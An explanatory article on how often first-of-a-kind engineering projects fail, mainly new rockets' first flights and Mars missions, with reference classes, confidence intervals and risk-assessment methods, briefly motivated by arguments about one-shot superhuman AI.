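# How often first-of-a-kind engineering fails under expert teams, and whether superhuman designers would fail less

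## What counts as a first attempt, and what counts as failure

First-of-a-kind engineering means designing and building a system with at least one essential part, combination of parts or operating condition that nobody has used in service before. Examples include a new rocket, a new kind of space probe, a bridge much longer or lighter than its predecessors, and the first plant to run a new industrial process. Competent people design these systems, but a fair number still fail the first time they are put to actual use. Regulators and planners have long wanted to know how many. People now also cite the records of first attempts in an argument about superhuman AI, because its builders may not get a second try if the first goes badly.

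Rocket Lab's small rocket, the Electron, first flew on 25 May 2017 and did not reach orbit. According to the company's own investigation, summarised by SatNews (2017), a contractor's ground equipment lost contact with the vehicle four minutes after liftoff, and safety officials ended the flight as their procedures required. The contractor had left an error-correction setting switched off. The Electron was on its planned path at that moment, and Rocket Lab made no major change to the hardware afterwards. On 20 June 2024 the rocket flew for the fiftieth time and released all five of its customer's satellites, as Spaceflight Now reported in *Rocket Lab successfully launches its 50th Electron rocket* (2024). The first mission failed, but probably not because of the rocket's design, though a flight that stops after four minutes can't prove that the rest of the ascent would have worked.

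### First attempts and untested regimes

A first attempt is the first full use of a design in the conditions it was designed for. For a rocket, that is the first launch meant to reach orbit, not an engine firing on a test stand. Rocket Lab's 2017 flight, "It's a Test", counts as a first attempt despite its name because the company was aiming for orbit.

Counting failures also requires deciding when a flight begins. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, chose liftoff in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). The agency had considered engine ignition, but launch teams sometimes shut engines down on the pad as planned, and nobody would call that a failed flight. Starting at liftoff leaves a rocket that explodes on the pad without rising out of the flight history, which makes launch records look slightly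 better than they should.

An untested regime is a set of conditions (size, speed, load, duration, environment) in which nobody has checked the design's assumptions. A first attempt usually takes a design into one, but a later use can too. The FAA guide's example is the space shuttle's solid boosters, where leaks of hot gas past the rubber O-ring seals were correlated with air temperature. Challenger broke up on the shuttle programme's 25th mission, which was in an untested regime because the morning was colder than at any earlier launch.

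### Four meanings of "new"

A new launch vehicle has no formal definition, according to a note in the 2005 guide. In practice, engineers call a project new when it involves a new design, a new combination of proven parts, a new environment or a new team, and a single project can be new in all of these ways.

A new design has an engine, stage or structure that nobody has used before. According to the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular released for comment in 2025, a rocket's past flights are poor evidence about its next one after a large change in a stage's size, propulsion or control system, but not after a joint is redesigned or a guidance algorithm is refined.

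A new combination consists of parts that have all worked, but never together. The draft circular includes in this category a rocket that an operator assembles from its own flown stages and guidance system. *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to NASA's systems engineering handbook, treats such combinations similarly. NASA rates technologies on a readiness scale whose top level, 9, is for parts with a record of successful use. If engineers have never integrated a set of highly rated parts, the assembled unit gets a lower rating than the parts, and how much lower is a matter of judgement.

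Under NASA's procedure, a proven part's rating also drops from 9 to 5 when the part is moved into a new environment, at least until analysis shows that the new conditions are close to the old ones. According to the handbook, projects often skimp on development work for such "heritage" parts because people think of them as finished.

A new team may be the hardest kind of novelty to define. The FAA's 2005 guide classed a developer as experienced once it had produced a rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less. Two launches without a failure are enough to qualify, since the guide's table gives an estimate of 28% for that record. But *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), a NASA study by Cross and Vesely, requires at least five successful launches before it classes an organisation as experienced.

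Cross and Vesely count a rocket as new if it has a different upper stage or a different arrangement of strap-on boosters, so the Atlas 5 enters their data as nine new vehicles. The broader the definition, the more slightly changed designs it includes, and the lower the failure rate is likely to be. The space engineer Tom Hill made a similar complaint about counts of first-launch successes in *First flight success isn't the whole story* (2006). Of 25 rockets listed as having succeeded on their first launch, he marked nine as descendants of rockets or missiles that had already flown. The Atlas B reached orbit on its first try, but only after its parent missile, the Atlas A, had needed three tries to fly successfully.

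### Grades of failure

Failures come in at least four grades. A total loss destroys the system or leaves it useless. A partial success does some of the job. In a performance shortfall, a plant produces a smaller share of its design capacity than its planners assumed. In an overrun, the project works but finishes late and over budget.

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a public log of orbital launches, found scoring each one as pass or fail "rather a blunt instrument". In Jonathan's Space Report's *Launch Vehicle Statistics* (2012), he proposed a scale from 0 to 1. A launch with a single payload gets 1 for full success, 0.75 for an orbit that is off target but usable, 0.40 for an unusable orbit and 0 for no orbit. He gave the first Delta 4 Heavy 0.45 because its 2004 flight left the main payload in a poor orbit and the secondary payload in none. When he has to classify a launch as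 a success or a failure, he counts 0.75 or less as failure, though he grants that one could argue for a lower threshold. The second flight of Europe's Ariane 5 scored exactly 0.75, so a slightly lower threshold would make it a success.

McDowell scored what the customer got, while the FAA is concerned with the safety of people on the ground. Its draft circular explicitly separates the two. A satellite that never switches on is a mission failure, but the FAA records no failure if every object followed its planned path. A rocket may also fall well short of its expected performance and still reach orbit because its payload was light. The FAA counts that as a failure, because with a heavier payload the rocket might have come down outside its planned hazard areas. One entry in the agency's sample list of failure types, in which safety officers lose their data and the second stage loses thrust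 as a result, closely fits the first Electron launch.

Changing the definition of failure after the fact can reduce the number of failures counted, even to zero. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, gives an example from the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. Under FAA practice a cracked blade counted as a failure, and inspectors had found many cracks. Shuttle officials proposed to count only blades that had broken right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

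Pooling all grades of failure into one rate can mislead. Suppose that of ten first-of-a-kind plants, one burns down, two run at half capacity for a year, five open late but run well, and two go to plan. The failure rate is 10%, 30% or 80%, depending on which outcomes count as failure. NASA's handbook describes a similar pattern, in which bringing in new technology frequently causes delays and overruns, and occasionally cancellation or failure. A delay can even be a good sign about the first attempt, if it came from engineers finding and fixing a fault before anyone relied on the system. Only losses that nobody could have repaired can support an argument about undertakings that allow no second try.

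### Base rates and reference classes

One can estimate a new project's chance of failure from how often similar projects failed. The past projects chosen for comparison are called the reference class, and the share of them that failed is the base rate. The base rate is easy to calculate, but estimates differ because people choose different reference classes.

The FAA's draft circular includes a worked example using the first two flights of new rockets from new operators. Of these 67 flights, 19 (28%) failed. The agency then sorted the flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. In one group, 10 of 14 flights (71%) failed, while the other two groups had failure rates of 15% and 19%. A company planning its first launch could therefore honestly quote a 28% failure rate even if the rate for its own group was 71% or 15%.

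Feynman's appendix describes a case with higher stakes, the estimated risk of losing a space shuttle. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs, and said special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA management put the shuttle's risk at about 1 in 100,000, and NASA officials objected to the comparison with those rockets because they carried no crew. The shuttle did differ from the rockets, but that difference was not evidence of a failure rate thousands of times lower, and the officials had no other class of vehicles with a comparable record to cite.

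### Reliability growth

Feynman's distinction between early and mature rockets depends on reliability growth, which means that a design fails less often as people keep using it and fix the faults they find. Many of those faults are latent design errors, present from the start but visible only under particular conditions. Early use exposes the most common ones. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, and Feynman noted that 13 of them came in the first half of that time.

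The usual engineering estimate, a probabilistic risk assessment, misses this early period. It calculates a system's chance of failure from the failure probabilities of its parts. Cross and Vesely point out that such models typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed many of the design and installation errors. They put the first-flight risk of an average rocket at up to ten times its mature risk. For one hypothetical rocket, they estimate a failure chance of about 1 in 7 on the first flight and 1 in 75 after ten flights. The lower figure assumes that all ten flights succeeded, so it reflects both the fixes engineers make between launches and the evidence that this particular rocket was sound to begin with. The risk never reaches zero. Electron's 41st mission failed about two and a half minutes after liftoff, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Rocket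 Lab Electron Launch Fails for First Time in More than Two Years*.

### How little a small sample can settle

Most first-of-a-kind records are short. Suppose that two of five attempts fail. The observed rate is 40%, but quite different underlying rates could easily have produced the same result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out the range. With p for the observed share of failures, n for the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

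(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For two failures in five attempts, this gives a failure rate of 0.443 ± 0.326, or about 12% to 77%, so the data fit a design that fails one time in eight as well as one that fails three times in four. After five successes in five attempts, the interval still reaches up to 43%. With 20 failures in 50 attempts, it narrows to between 28% and 54%, which is still wide, and few kinds of first-of-a-kind system have 50 cases to count. The FAA's 2005 table uses only 60% confidence and still gives a range of 17% to 67% for two failures in five.

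The formula also assumes that every attempt carries the same risk, which is false when reliability improves between attempts. A company that lost its first two rockets and then flew three successfully is in a better position than one that lost its last two, although both have had two failures in five launches.

Small samples limit how finely a reference class can be divided. In the FAA's worked example, the group with 10 failures in 14 has a Wilson interval of 45% to 88%, and the group with 4 in 27 has one of 6% to 32%. These intervals don't overlap, so the distinction is useful to a planner. The third group, with 5 failures in 26, has an interval of 9% to 38%, which makes it hard to distinguish from the group with 4 in 27. The FAA used a different statistical method and also concluded that the high-risk group is distinct, but that the other two are not distinct enough to justify separate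 categories.

### Failures people remember and projects nobody tried

People remember famous failures better than quiet successes, so they tend to overestimate how often first attempts fail. Hill, a rocket engineer, wrote his article days after SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed on its first flight in March 2006. He had blamed the loss on "first flight blues", and was surprised to learn that slightly more than half of the first launches on a colleague's list had succeeded. Someone who knows bridges only from newsreel footage of a collapse will overestimate by more. A complete log of launches removes most of this bias, but a collection of case studies doesn't, because somebody picked the cases, usually for being instructive.

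Projects that never happen distort the record in the opposite direction. Engineers don't build a bridge they judge too risky, and a sponsor who loses faith in a probe cancels it before launch. Records of first attempts therefore cover only designs that somebody believed in enough to pay for, and the failure rate across everything people have wanted to build would presumably be higher. Teams also differ a good deal in how much confidence they need before going ahead. The FAA's draft circular notes that developers who follow a "fail fast, fail forward" approach lose more of their early flights than those who try to remove weaknesses before launch, as US government programmes traditionally did. No one takes the first approach with a road bridge. Better designers may also take on harder projects, so their failure rate could stay level while their ability rose.

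## Launch records: how often new rockets fail on their first flight

Rockets supply the best evidence about first attempts, because launches are public, fairly numerous and mostly easy to classify as successes or failures. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, an article that draws on the Seradata launch database, reports 18 failures in 40 first flights (45%) for rockets introduced since 2010. NASA's figure for experienced American developers is only about 1 in 10. Both figures look plausible, since they cover different rockets, and most of the gap is due to who built them.

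### Flight by flight since 2010

The launch that prompted Slingshot's article was fairly ordinary for a first flight. On 30 March 2025, the German company Isar Aerospace launched its first Spectrum, a 28-metre two-stage rocket, from Andøya in northern Norway. After about 21 seconds, the first stage seemed to over-correct its steering. The automatic safety system shut down the engines, and the rocket fell into the sea and exploded. Isar's chief executive, Daniel Metzler, called the flight "a great success", which Slingshot found unconvincing. Spectrum reached orbit on its next flight, in September 2026.

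Failures became much rarer after the first two flights of a new rocket:

| Flight | Launches | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Second | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| Third | 18 | 1 | 6% |
| Fourth | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Fifth | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Some of that improvement could come from the worst designs dropping out, which would make later flights look better even if nobody had learned anything. Five of the rockets, including Relativity's Terran 1 and ABL's RS-1, failed once and had not flown again when Slingshot published. But failures also fell among the 26 rockets that flew at least twice, from 13 on the first flight to 7 on the second. The improvement is therefore probably real, though with numbers this small, luck may account for part of it.

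Dropouts also distort the summary figure of 7 failures in 60 flights (11.7%) at the foot of Slingshot's table, because it covers only the 12 rockets that reached a fifth flight. Counting every flight in the table gives 28 failures in 109, or 26%.

### Older counts

The failure rate for first flights has hardly changed since the start of the space age. The list that surprised Hill, from Day's *Our rockets always blow up* (2006), covers the first orbital attempt of each rocket family since Sputnik. It records 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures (44%).

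The Space Review's *First flight facts* argued that the earliest rockets are a poor guide to modern ones because almost nobody in the 1950s knew how to build a launcher. Counting from 1980 is more reasonable, but it doesn't lower the first-flight failure rate. Of the 29 truly new rockets that flew between 1980 and March 2002, 14 (48%) failed on their first mission, compared with about 6% of all launches since 1980.

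Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) found 11 failures in 22 first flights since 1990. Only 3 of the 10 first flights since 2000 had failed, and Seradata took this as a sign that brand-new rockets were getting more reliable. Launches over the following decade did not confirm this. Ten flights were too few to establish a trend, and many start-ups were about to enter the business.

All four counts fall between 44% and 50%, though they overlap in time and so aren't independent. The mix of builders changed over those seventy years, so the similar rates don't show that engineers learned nothing. The Space Review found first-flight failure rates of 33% for experienced companies and 73% for novices. On second flights the rates were 38% and 57%. The novices' rate fell to 33% on their third launch, partly because several of the firms that failed twice had gone out of business by then. The article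 also says a novice is nearly certain to have a failure in its first two launches, but its own rates imply a probability of about 88% if the two flights are independent (1 − 0.27 × 0.43).

The FAA's 2005 guide covers the same period and reports 8 failures in 11 launches for newcomers and 5 in 18 for experienced developers. The Space Review's percentages imply one more failure, probably because the FAA scores flights by danger to the public, while The Space Review scores them by whether the payload reached its destination.

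Newcomers' launch record reflects more than inexperience. They tend to have less money for testing, and they mostly build small rockets. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), a research centre that advises the US government on launches, found that both small and heavy rockets have historically been less reliable than medium ones such as the Atlas 5 and Falcon 9.

### NASA's one in ten

Cross and Vesely counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new American rockets between 1980 and 2017. The failure rate was about 1 in 10, with a 90% confidence range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. They pooled first and second flights because the failure histories looked similar and pooling gave a larger sample.

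The list leaves out newcomers and counts modest variants as new vehicles, and both choices lower the reported first-flight failure rate. At least 29 of the vehicles listed are versions of the Delta.

The names in Slingshot's table, which cover 39 of the 40 rockets, allow a rough estimate for the case in between, a wholly new rocket from an experienced developer. By NASA's rule of five successes, 20 of the 39 came from experienced developers, and 4 of those failed on their first flight (20%). The other 19 came from newcomers, and 14 of those failed (74%).

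Some of this sorting is debatable. SpaceX counts as a newcomer for the Falcon 9 because only two of its Falcon 1 launches had succeeded by then. The four failures by experienced teams are Europe's Ariane 6, India's SSLV, and Japan's H3 and SS-520. The Ariane 6 reached orbit and released satellites before its upper stage failed to restart, so many people would call it a partial success. The SS-520 is a converted sounding rocket. Excluding it and three others that rely heavily on earlier or sister rockets (Vega-C, Angara A5 and NASA's Space Launch System) leaves 3 failures in 16, or 19%.

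Wholly new rockets from experienced teams failed on 4 of 20 first flights, so one in five is a fair guess for such designs, though the 95% interval runs from 8% to 42%. Excluding newcomers lowers the failure rate from 45% to about 20%. NASA's rate is lower still, at 10%, probably mostly because it counts variants as new rockets, though its restriction to American rockets may also contribute.

The difference in failure rates between newcomers and veterans helps in estimating how much a better designer could achieve. Both groups face the same physics, so many of the newcomers' failures presumably had causes that other engineers already knew how to avoid. Veterans' failures are a better guide to how much of the difficulty comes from the rocket being new.

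### From parts to a whole rocket

Cross and Vesely also estimated the failure rate of a hypothetical two-stage rocket from the failure rates of its parts. The first stage has three liquid engines and two solid boosters, and the upper stage has two liquid engines. They assigned each of the 15 historical failures to a type of part, then divided the number of failures for each type by the number of such parts that had flown. First-stage liquid engines, for instance, had 2 failures in 203, or just under 1% per engine.

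If a single unit fails with probability p and the rocket carries n of them, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three first-stage engines this is 1 − 0.99015³, or 2.9%. The rocket succeeds only if every type of part does, so the chances of survival multiply:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P₇)

| Part | Failures / units flown | Units on this rocket | Chance of failure | With credit for proven hardware |
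|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (electronics and software) | 2 / 151 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 / 203 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Solid boosters | 1 / 161 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 / 148 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Fairing separation | 3 / 149 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Engine steering | 1 / 512 | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Whole rocket | | | 13.4% | 9.0% |

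Multiplying the survival chances gives 0.866, so the probability of failure is 0.134, or about 1 in 7.5. (Adding the seven risks would give 0.142, which is slightly too high because it counts a flight twice if two parts fail.) That probability of failure is higher than the historical 1 in 10 because this rocket has more engines than average.

The last column shows the effect of reusing hardware. Cross and Vesely assume that the solid boosters, the upper-stage engines and their steering have already flown on other rockets, and treat each as having five previous flights. This lowers the total by about a third, to 0.090. Roughly 85% of what remains comes from the parts that are still new: the first-stage engines, the avionics and the two separation systems.

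Each part's failure rate is based on only one, two or three failures, so one more upper-stage engine failure would raise that engine's risk from 2.0% to 2.7%. The method also assumes that a new rocket will fail in the ways old ones did, but Cross and Vesely warn that new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen.

They suggest that an assurance programme that finds and fixes every latent fault before launch would make a first flight as safe as a flight after ten successes. In their table, that cuts the risk by 90%. This figure rests on an assumption and doesn't estimate what a far better designer could do, since nobody has observed a group of rockets that went through a perfect review. The odds of failure in the table run 1 in 7, 1 in 14, 1 in 21, 1 in 28 and so on, with the second number rising by about seven after each success, as a formula for updating on successes would produce.

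### What a risk assessment leaves out

A conventional probabilistic risk assessment uses similar arithmetic but describes a mature vehicle. It largely leaves out early design errors, lapses in quality control, and unexpected effects of the flight environment.

Shared causes make the error worse. Suppose a rocket has two guidance computers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down. If breakdowns are independent, both computers fail once in a million flights. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that they share a design fault that the first flight will trigger. The risk of losing both is then about 1 in 100, and the backup barely reduces it. A similar fault destroyed the first Ariane 5, whose backup computer ran the same software as the main one. Cross and Vesely expect such dependencies in new rockets because engineers can do only limited testing of the whole system before it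 flies.

Their remedy is to blend the two estimates:

p = (1 − f)p₀ + f·pₑ

Here p₀ is the risk assessment's figure for a mature vehicle, pₑ is the figure from early flights, and f measures how new the hardware still is. A completely new fairing gets f = 1, while upper-stage engines with credit for five flights get f = 0.12. If the mature figure is 1%, the early figure is 13% and f is 0.5, the blended risk is 7%. The formula is sensible, but choosing f takes judgement, and a team overconfident in its hardware will choose a low value.

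Design isn't the only cause of launch failures. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) reviewed all 795 American orbital launches from 1980 to 2015. In 52 of them, the launch vehicle failed to deliver its payload properly or damaged it on the way. Of these, 31 never put the payload into orbit, 13 reached the wrong orbit, and 8 reached the right one but not as planned or with damage. The last group includes the shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003.

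Go and colleagues attributed 35% of the 52 failures to design, 48% to process and 6% to weather, and left 11% unexplained. They separated design from process by whether the investigators' main recommendation was to change the design or a procedure. Process includes errors in manufacturing, assembly, inspection and repair, but also software errors, which a better designer could presumably prevent. Better design might therefore prevent more than 35% of failures. Most of the 795 flights were by rocket models that had flown before, and design faults probably cause a larger share of failures on first flights.

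### Choosing a number before launch

Regulators have to judge the danger a new rocket poses to people on the ground before it has a flight record. In October 2000 the FAA proposed to assign every new rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15, and to use the rocket's own record after that. The agency later called this method rigid and replaced it.

A fixed failure probability of 0.31 was too low for some flights and much too high for others. It would have applied to a start-up's first launch, when the record for newcomers was 8 failures in 11. It would also have applied to a rocket with 14 straight successes, whereas the FAA's 2005 table gives 0.07 after only ten. The guide that replaced the fixed figure takes the developer's experience into account. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the starting estimate is the upper end of a 60% confidence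 interval on the failure rate of comparable vehicles. That is about 86% for newcomers, who failed 8 times in 11, and about 40% for experienced developers, who failed 5 times in 18. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, which suits an agency deciding how far to keep the public from the flight path, but they would mislead an investor who wanted the most likely outcome.

The FAA also accepts Bayesian estimates, which start with a prior belief and revise it after each flight. The guide's simplest version assumes one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights, so the estimated probability of failure is (failures + 1) / (flights + 2). No failures in two flights gives 25%, and two failures in eight gives 30%. The guide allows this formula only after two real flights. Before then, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, and a prior based on similar vehicles is better than an imaginary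 record.

The guide cites work by the risk analysts Seth Guikema and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell as an example of a valid Bayesian approach. In *Probability of infancy problems for space launch vehicles* (2005), they studied the first five launches of each rocket. They estimated that the average failure rate was about 1 in 3 on the first flight and 1 in 4 on the second, with lower rates on the third to fifth. Their Bayesian analysis suggested that the risk differs between early flights, but even with several decades of launches, a conventional significance test at the 95% level could not confirm this.

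### First flights in 2025 and 2026

Launch companies and agencies introduced an unusual number of rockets between January 2025 and early December 2026. Leaving Starship aside for now, 24 new rockets or new versions made a first flight:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| New designs | New Glenn, Zhuque-3, Long March 12A, Kinetica 2, Soyuz-5, Long March 12B, Long March 10B, Vikram-1, Pallas-1 | Spectrum, Eris, HANBIT-Nano, Ceres-2, Tianlong-3 |
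| New versions of existing rockets | Long March 8A, Vulcan with four boosters, H3-24W, H3-24L, H3-30S, Ariane 64, Ariane 64 Block 2, Soyuz-2.1b with Volga stage, Zhuque-2E Block 2 | Vulcan with six boosters |

Five of the 14 new designs failed (36%), as did one of the 10 new versions (10%). The 10% rate matches NASA's, which fits the idea that variants lower NASA's rate. A few entries are debatable because launch lists differ on whether Soyuz-5 was meant to reach orbit on its first flight, and the three new Long March rockets share a family name with older ones. Counting those three as new versions would change the failure rates to 5 in 11 for new designs and 1 in 13 for new versions.

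Spectrum and New Glenn were already in Slingshot's table. Adding the other 12 new designs brings the count since 2010 to 22 failures in 52 first flights, or 42%. Newcomers again failed more often than experienced developers. Four of the newcomers' seven designs failed in these two years, compared with one of the seven from experienced developers, Ceres-2 from the Chinese company Galactic Energy. With Slingshot's named rockets included, experienced developers have failed on 5 of 27 first flights (19%) and newcomers on 17 of 24 (71%). The 95% intervals, 8% to 37% and 51% to 85%, do not overlap.

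Mature rockets fail far less often than new ones. The world made 616 orbital launch attempts in 2025 and 2026 up to early December, and 21 failed (3.4%). SpaceX's Falcon rockets made 295 of those launches without a loss. Countries that launch less often have had higher failure rates. France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea had 51 failures in 538 launches (9.5%) up to the end of 2023, according to *Space vehicle reliability assessment for selected medium space powers* (Norris, Bettinger and Grile, 2025). That is still about half the first-flight failure rate of experienced developers.

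### After a good debut

A successful first flight improves the odds for the second, but it doesn't make a design mature. Of the 13 rockets in Slingshot's table that succeeded the first time and flew again, two failed on the second attempt, China's Long March 5 and Europe's Vega-C. Of the 13 that failed first and flew again, five failed a second time. Two of the largest new American rockets have since had expensive problems after successful first flights.

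Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025 and on its second later that year. Its third flight, the first to reuse a first stage, failed in 2026. On 28 May 2026, the next rocket exploded on its pad during an engine test, a week before its planned launch (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral*, 2026). Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, blamed the main oxygen valve in one of the rocket's BE-4 engines, a model that had already flown on both New Glenn and Vulcan (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion*, 2026). Because the rocket never lifted off, the FAA's rules exclude the explosion from New Glenn's flight history, and its official record remains two successes in three flights.

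Vulcan comes from United Launch Alliance (ULA), the company behind the Atlas 5 and one of the most experienced rocket developers. Vulcan's first flight, in January 2024, went well. On the second, in October 2024, a solid booster lost its nozzle, but the rocket still reached orbit, and Slingshot's table lists the flight as a success. On 15 November 2026, ULA lost its fifth Vulcan and 40 Amazon internet satellites on a flight meant to return the rocket to service (Smith, 2026, *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*). *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (CBS News, 2026) describes the loss as the company's first outright launch failure. ULA reported trouble about ten minutes into the flight. Two days later, *ULA lost a Vulcan Centaur rocket 10 minutes after launch* (Wall, 2026) reported the company's early finding that booster performance had been low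 from just after liftoff.

The Vulcan loss can be classified in two ways. A table like Slingshot's would list it as a fifth-flight failure of a rocket that succeeded on its first flight. Cross and Vesely's rule would count it as a first-flight failure by an experienced developer, because no Vulcan had flown with six solid boosters before. Their rule may be more informative here if the boosters turn out to be the cause, since it treats the six-booster configuration as new.

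### Starship and planned losses

SpaceX's Starship is harder to classify, because the company expected to lose vehicles and planned for it. It lost the first full Starship about four minutes after liftoff in April 2023, and three of the five flights in 2025 failed. But Foust (2026) explains in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that the first 13 flights were all deliberately suborbital. A ship on a suborbital path comes down by itself even if its engines never restart, which limits the danger from a breakdown.

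SpaceX also kept changing the design between flights. In May 2026, Flight 12 introduced a redesigned version with more powerful engines. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early, and more failed to run properly during the booster's attempted return, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Each redesign adds new faults along with fixes, so it is harder to judge how much reliability improved across the 14 flights than it would be for a fixed design.

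Flight 14, on 28 September 2026, was the first to aim for orbit. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down during the climb, and SpaceX's commentator announced that the ship would not attempt orbit. Controllers then checked the engines needed for the rest of the mission, found them healthy and decided to go ahead. A 19-second burn put the ship into orbit about 275 kilometres up, and it released 26 working satellites. SpaceX cut the mission from about six orbits to fewer than two as a precaution.

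According to SpaceX's summary, reproduced by David (2026) in *SpaceX Report*, the company deliberately burned through the remaining oxygen in the booster's main tank on that flight to find the limits of its performance, and set off the destruct system after splashdown to demonstrate that it worked. There were also unplanned faults, as two engines failed to relight for the return burn and two for the landing burn. A simple count of lost hardware would mix deliberate losses with faults.

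Starship's first attempt was a failure in 2023 if we count the first launch of the complete rocket, and a success in 2026 if we count the first launch meant for orbit. The launch meant for orbit is the better choice because SpaceX built Starship to reach orbit. Using it also treats Starship the same way as SpaceX's Falcon 1, which aimed for orbit from its first flight. Falcon 1's first three flights failed, each for a different reason, and the record should include all three.

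But scoring Flight 14 as an ordinary first-flight success would hide the losses on the 13 flights before it. NASA's Space Launch System reached orbit on its first flight of any kind, whereas Starship's engineers could learn from the faults on those earlier flights. The fairest treatment is to record Flight 14 as a successful first attempt, report the 13 earlier flights as tests with their own losses, and leave Starship out of pooled first-flight rates. Including it would only change the total from 22 failures in 52 to 22 in 53.

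## Mission records: space probes lost and space probes that worked first time

If a rocket's first launch fails, its builders can usually launch another copy, but a space probe is often the only one of its kind, and the hardest part of its mission may come months or years after it leaves Earth. Some probes have been lost in well-documented failures, yet some very difficult missions have worked on the first try when few people would have expected them to.

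### Why probes are a hard test

Most probes are largely custom-built, even when they start from an existing design. Mars Observer, an orbiter that NASA lost in 1993, began as a lightly modified weather satellite. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), engineers changed many of its systems so heavily that the originals' good record in Earth orbit no longer applied. Other systems flew unchanged, although nobody had checked that they would work on a three-year mission to another planet.

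After launch, nobody can reach the hardware. Controllers have rescued many probes by sending new software, but this works only while a probe has power and can receive signals from Earth. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay that uses space probes as an analogy for superhuman AI, compares remote repair to an aeroplane's wings, which hold up the aeroplane's weight without getting rid of it. Signals from Mars Observer took 19 minutes to reach Earth, while a descent to the Martian surface takes about seven, so a lander has to land itself.

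Engineers can't rehearse a space probe's whole journey on Earth. They have vacuum chambers, vibration tables and wind tunnels, but no laboratory can reproduce months of weightlessness, or Martian air and Martian gravity together. So they test the probe in pieces and calculate how the pieces will behave when combined.

### Mars missions by decade and agency

The table covers every mission launched to Mars from 1960 to 2020, except probes that only flew past the planet on their way elsewhere. It separates launch failures from spacecraft failures, as Wikipedia's *List of missions to Mars* does. Each launch counts once, and "partial" means a substantial part of the mission worked. Europe's Mars Express, for example, reached orbit, but its lander, Beagle 2, never made contact with Earth.

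| Decade | Agency | Missions | Lost at launch | Probe lost | Partial | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | NASA | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1960s | Soviet Union | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970s | NASA | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1980s | Soviet Union | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1990s | NASA | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1990s | Russia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990s | Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
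| 2000s | NASA | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2000s | Europe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2010s | NASA | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2010s | Russia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010s | Europe, with Russia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2010s | India | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | NASA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | China | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 47 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 20 |

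Some entries are judgement calls. NASA credits six of the seven Soviet missions of the 1970s with partial success. The table counts only four as partial successes, because Mars 4 failed to enter orbit and the lander from Mars 7 missed the planet. The table counts Russia's Phobos-Grunt as a lost probe, even though it never left Earth orbit, because the launch rocket worked and the probe's own engine didn't fire.

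Of the 47 Mars missions in the table, 20 were outright losses, which roughly matches the common claim that about half of all Mars missions fail. But rockets caused 10 of those losses, and 14 of the 20 were Soviet or Russian. Of the 37 probes that survived launch, 10 (27%) were total losses. NASA lost 3 of its 20 probes that survived launch.

NASA's losses clustered in the 1990s rather than falling steadily with experience. Its first six probes to survive launch all worked, it lost three of the five that followed in the 1990s, and the next nine all worked. If three losses fell at random among the 20 probes, the chance that all three would land in those five is 10 in 1,140, or just under 1%. This slightly overstates the case against chance, because the decade was chosen after the losses were known, but bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

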